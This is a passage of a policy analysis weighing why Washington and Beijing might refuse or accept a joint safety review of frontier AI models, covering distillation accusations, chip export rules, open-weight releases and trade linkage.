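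The protocol also didn't reach every Chinese company. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but leaving also reduced the risk that American inspectors would read their auditors' files. A developer could similarly keep a dangerous model off the American market without making it any less capable of hacking.

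## Why might Washington or Beijing refuse, and what do supporters answer?

Neither government has had to refuse a joint review, because the detailed proposals all come from outside experts. But officials and state media in both countries have already made the arguments they would probably use. On 24 September, hours before he met Xi at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China felt the same, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The two leaders then set up the dialogue and the incident channel, but neither agreed to slow anything down (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

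### The disputes that feed the mistrust

On 8 July a Chinese government database of software flaws warned of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Huang in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code*, versions from April to June could send a user's location and identity to remote servers without consent. The database advised users to uninstall or update the tool, which is narrower than a ban on Anthropic's models.

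An Anthropic employee said the code was an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The feature that alarmed Chinese officials was therefore partly meant to catch Chinese companies. Anthropic's terms already forbade sales to Chinese-controlled companies, though some got round this through cloud services and subsidiaries in Singapore. Alibaba told its staff to delete all Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*.

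On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI turned American companies' complaints about distillation into an official accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". The agencies added that this was "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

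The agencies accuse DeepSeek of copying GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek updated both models later, so the agencies may have the dates wrong rather than the accusation. Even so, the mismatch gives Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss the agencies' other claims.

Chinese regulators seem to have taken a related complaint seriously. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent live customer conversations through Claude and trained on the replies. The CAC then sent officials to both companies because it feared that military, police and corporate information had leaked to the United States. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* attributes this account to the news site The Information. The investigation alone does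 not prove Anthropic's allegation or show that information leaked.

In October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and any outside services that use its models, from their systems. The department said DeepSeek could transfer sensitive data to China. On the same day the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets. China's Commerce Ministry demanded that Washington "immediately correct wrong practices" and urged it to make full use of the AI dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

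The chip rules of 16 November covered sales to China and also advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, The Straits Times reported. Those customers could include the laboratories that would test models for Beijing.

A joint review would not settle most of these disputes. Homeland Security's complaint about DeepSeek and the Chinese complaint about Claude Code are both about where a user's data goes, which a test of whether a model can hack a network or help make a pathogen would not show. This weakens MacCarthy's argument that safety certificates would keep each country's models on sale in the other. American agencies might still refuse to use a DeepSeek model that passed every test.

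### Washington's case for refusing

The most common American objection is that a review would slow the United States while it is ahead. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent, who manages the talks with China, said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

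Supporters can reply that a delay which applies to both countries leaves the lead unchanged. Suppose an American company has a model ready on 1 March and a Chinese rival will match it on 1 September. The gap stays at six months if both wait 30 days, and shrinks by a month if only the American company waits. The objection therefore depends on doubt that Beijing would hold its own companies back. A company can also keep developing its next model during a review, so a delay affects its sales more than its research. And a joint review could run in the weeks when developers can already give officials early access under Trump's June order, in which case it might add no delay.

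Others worry that a joint review would make Beijing look respectable. According to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told Congress in September that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", and called distillation "a polite scientific word for steal". An official who holds these views won't want to sign a joint report with a Chinese agency. Roytburg argues that Xi's talk of human control already lets Beijing pose as the responsible party while Trump rejects guardrails.

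Whether a review lets China gain credibility with little effort depends on how far up the scale it goes. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia AI figures showing that only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety results with any release over the past year. If Chinese officials had to share results (level 2), they would first have to get them from the other five. If they only had to describe their methods (level 1), they could look responsible without changing anything at those companies. Americans who worry about giving China credibility therefore have a reason to ask for more than Bessent has requested.

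The accusation about copying makes access harder to grant. The same three agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A company that followed this advice too broadly could mislead Chinese testers, who would have no easy way to know. A 200-run hacking test could also use 20 billion tokens, which may be comparable with what the agencies say six companies extracted over almost two years. Many of the test's tokens would come from the model rereading its own work on a narrow set of tasks, which would limit their value to a copier. Still, an American company could reasonably ask for the tests to take place on its own premises, or for the two governments to start with open-weight models.

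Finally, American officials fear that Beijing would ask for something in return. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. Bessent has linked the talks to American strength from the start. In May he said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", and that he didn't think they would be having them if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

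Supporters could use his reasoning to argue for moving quickly. If talks are only possible while the United States leads, it will have less influence over the terms as its lead shrinks. Estimates of the lead vary a lot. CAISI estimated it at about eight months in May, whereas Stanford University's AI Index found that the top American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in one popular ranking in March (Global Times, 2026). On either figure, waiting for a larger lead would be risky.

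### Beijing's case for refusing

Chinese commentators suspect that safety talks are meant to contain China. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to hold back China's technology. Xi said in July that the world should keep AI under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others".

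Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development added to Chinese suspicion because he also wanted Washington to keep its chip restrictions and slow China down. Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily compared the American companies' plan for coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

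American officials have given them some grounds. Lawder reported that Bessent told CNBC in May the administration would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, warned of distillation campaigns that "threaten to close the gap" with American companies. His concern was therefore partly about keeping a commercial lead, although his agency's job is to protect computer networks.

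Supporters reply that a review could bind American companies at least as tightly as Chinese ones. Yuyuan Tantian posted that substantive discussions can begin only after Washington shows that its safety rules are "equally effective for its own model companies", according to the Associated Press. Washington could cite its June order forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, but officials aimed that order at foreign users, so Beijing could see it as another export control. The voluntary accord that six American chief executives signed in September wouldn't meet the condition either, because nobody has to obey it.

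Beijing's resistance isn't fixed. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials first gave the idea of AI safety talks "the cold shoulder", partly because they were unhappy about export controls. He says they changed their minds when they saw that the world expected the two countries to lead and that talking had little downside. That is encouraging for dialogue, but a review that could delay a Chinese model would have an obvious downside for Beijing.

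A second fear is that rules could make it harder to release models with open weights. About 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face (models adapted from someone else's) now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The podcast describes open release as a geopolitical position for China. Such rules would reduce Beijing's influence in countries that can't afford American models, and would have little effect on American developers of closed models.

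Supporters' best answer is that some American officials would also lose from such rules. Bessent wants the United States to develop more open models to counter China's, and he told Congress that letting the large laboratories capture regulation would "stop innovation". If Washington proposed a rule that made open release nearly impossible, it would defeat its own policy. Kendra Schaefer, who researches technology policy at Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about openness. But according to the podcast's summary, China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would then close itself off and keep what had happened to itself.

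Chinese officials might also think that a review would make the American lead permanent. Chan notes that Chinese companies are trying to speed up and narrow the gap. But a limit on dangerous capabilities would at first mostly restrict American models, so it might even help Chinese companies.

The order of events could reverse that effect, however. Suppose an American company releases a powerful model in January, the governments agree on a limit in March, and a Chinese company releases an equally capable one in September. If the limit applies only to new releases, the Chinese model fails while the American one stays on sale. The governments could avoid this by also testing models already on the market, but an American company could then lose a product its customers rely on. Beijing would have good reason to insist on testing existing models, particularly while the chip rules make it more expensive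 for Chinese companies to catch up.

### Why supporters think both still need it

Supporters start with the threat from people neither government controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, new biological weapons, disinformation and armed drones among the ways terrorists could use AI against both countries. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he argues that intense competition makes diplomacy more necessary. Gewirtz adds that a country can't escape the problem by getting further ahead, because more capable models also make their owners more vulnerable.

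Sullivan also recalls that the simple promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions took more than a year to negotiate, because China is wary of American proposals to reduce risk. A review would involve much larger commitments, and if it took as long to negotiate, several generations of models would come out before it began.

Failures in one economy can also spread to the other. Sullivan warns that AI-driven trading could set off a market crash, which would be unlikely to stay in one country. American companies now sell Chinese models directly. According to Global Times, which cited the developer, Amazon's cloud service made GLM-5.3 generally available in October, about a month after CAISI reported on the model's hacking ability. Global Times also cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen in training one of its own systems. A hidden flaw in a popular Chinese model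 could therefore end up in American products, so American testers have good reason to look for one.

Each government also gains from testing at home. A US security firm recently found AI vulnerabilities in WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app, and Triolo told the Associated Press that this had caused concern in China. Chinese officials would presumably rather find the next such flaw themselves, and comparing methods with American testers might help them do so even if they don't trust the Americans. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the incident channel likewise depends on recognising "shared vulnerabilities" and doesn't need strategic trust first.

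These are good reasons to talk, but they don't show that either government would give anything up. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage, and told The Straits Times that little would change in the competition. A company racing a foreign rival may release a model even if it knows the model needs another month of testing.

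### Would separate national reviews be enough?

Each government could test models at home, without diplomacy, if it wants them to be safe for its own sake. It would give away no secrets, and a dispute over Taiwan couldn't interrupt the work. Both countries are already doing some of this. On 3 December the White House said that companies in its accord would hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models by the end of the year. Their boards would aim to review compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). China is drafting its compulsory standard for AI agents.

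This would cover much of what a joint review could do for open-weight models, but less for closed ones, because neither government can see the other country's versions with the filters off. It also wouldn't reassure the other side, because Beijing won't accept an American auditor's private report to a company's board as proof that a model is safe, and Washington won't accept a Chinese filing.

National measures can also make matters worse when they apply to the other country's products. Beijing, for example, treated the DeepSeek order as discrimination. If both governments had first run the same tests on the same models, Washington could at least have published the scores with its reasons, although its main concern in this case was data.

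### The countries outside the room

A bilateral review would also affect people whose governments had no part in it. A business in Nairobi that builds on free Chinese models would have to wait for new ones while Washington and Beijing argued about them. Roytburg reported that at the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan objected to safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Washington has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains with countries including Japan, Britain and Australia.

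Supporters can answer that the two countries make most of the strongest models, so an agreement between them would quickly cover most of the danger. Zhou Bo, a colleague of Sun's, said that progress between the two could be a useful example for others, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). A wider agreement isn't available for now, since Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. To give Pakistan's complaint a better answer, the two governments could publish whether each model passed and invite testers from other countries, some of which, like Britain and Japan, already have the skill. They could also limit the review to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which would make it hard to use the review to ration ordinary technology.

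### Where the two governments really part

Both governments say that AI should stay under human control and out of terrorists' hands, but they disagree about whether China's progress is itself a danger. Bessent says that the American lead is a defence, which implies that every Chinese advance makes America less safe. In Schaefer's account, Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A review could work around this disagreement by testing all models against one standard, whatever their origin, unless American officials regarded a good Chinese score as bad news.

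They also disagree about who should go first. Yuyuan Tantian wants Washington to regulate its own companies before substantive talks, while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, says that China can't be trusted to keep a promise and has "already rejected" slowing down. Parallel tests of open-weight models would avoid this problem because neither side would have to move first. For closed models, one government would eventually have to grant access before knowing whether the other would.

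Trade is the hardest of these differences because both capitals have reasons for and against linking it to safety. Thorbecke argues that nobody should exchange tariff truces or access to chips for promises about cross-border risks. Sun likewise separates competition over chips and models from the shared risks, and says the two countries are increasingly looking for ways to stop friction in one area from disrupting the rest.

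AI talks are already poorly separated from trade disputes. Bessent promised an exchange of testing practices in the same November speech in which he discussed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, The Straits Times reported. China's Commerce Ministry invoked the AI dialogue when it complained about the DeepSeek order. The US Commerce Department writes the chip rules and also houses CAISI, so Chinese testers would be dealing with the department that restricts their access to chips.

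Trading chips for a safety review would be a bad bargain. Bessent says that Chinese companies are ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence. If Beijing wanted chips in return for a review, it would presumably want better ones. Washington is least willing to sell those, and they would help Chinese companies build stronger models, adding to the risks under review.

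The talks have so far survived this mixture, and AI stayed on the agenda in Shenzhen even after the November chip rules. But neither government had to give anything up for those talks, while a review could delay a valuable product during a trade dispute. Officials could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing that tests already under way would continue whatever happened to tariffs or chips. They could test that clause as early as January, when the current trade truce ends.
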